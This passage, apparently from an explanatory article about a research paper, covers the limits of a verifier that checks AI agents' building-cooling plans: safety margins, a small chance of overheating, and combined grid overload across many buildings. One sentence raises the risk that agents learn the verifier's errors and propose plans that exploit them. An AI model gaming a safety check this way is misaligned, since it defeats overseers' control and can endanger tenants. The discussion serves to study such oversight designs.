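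Nobody has deployed or tested the proposal, and the afternoon is an invented example. It uses a safety margin of 1 degree at 95% confidence, but the paper says that margins in real buildings are commonly larger. With a margin of 2 degrees, the verifier could accept only plans with a predicted peak of 26 degrees or less, so the tenants' agent could never use its power to relax the limit. With the 1-degree margin, the accepted plan has about a 1.6% chance of exceeding 28 degrees in the hottest rooms, if prediction errors follow a normal distribution. Agents may also learn where the verifier's model is wrong and propose plans that exploit its errors.

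The paper leaves open whether the design would work across a district with thousands of events at once. A verifier that checks one building could miss a problem that many buildings create together. If a hundred buildings return to full cooling at 16:00, each may stay within its own power limit while their combined demand overloads the local grid. The paper notes a similar gap in the European Union's AI Act, which assesses systems and providers one at a time and doesn't expressly cover what happens when many compliant agents interact.
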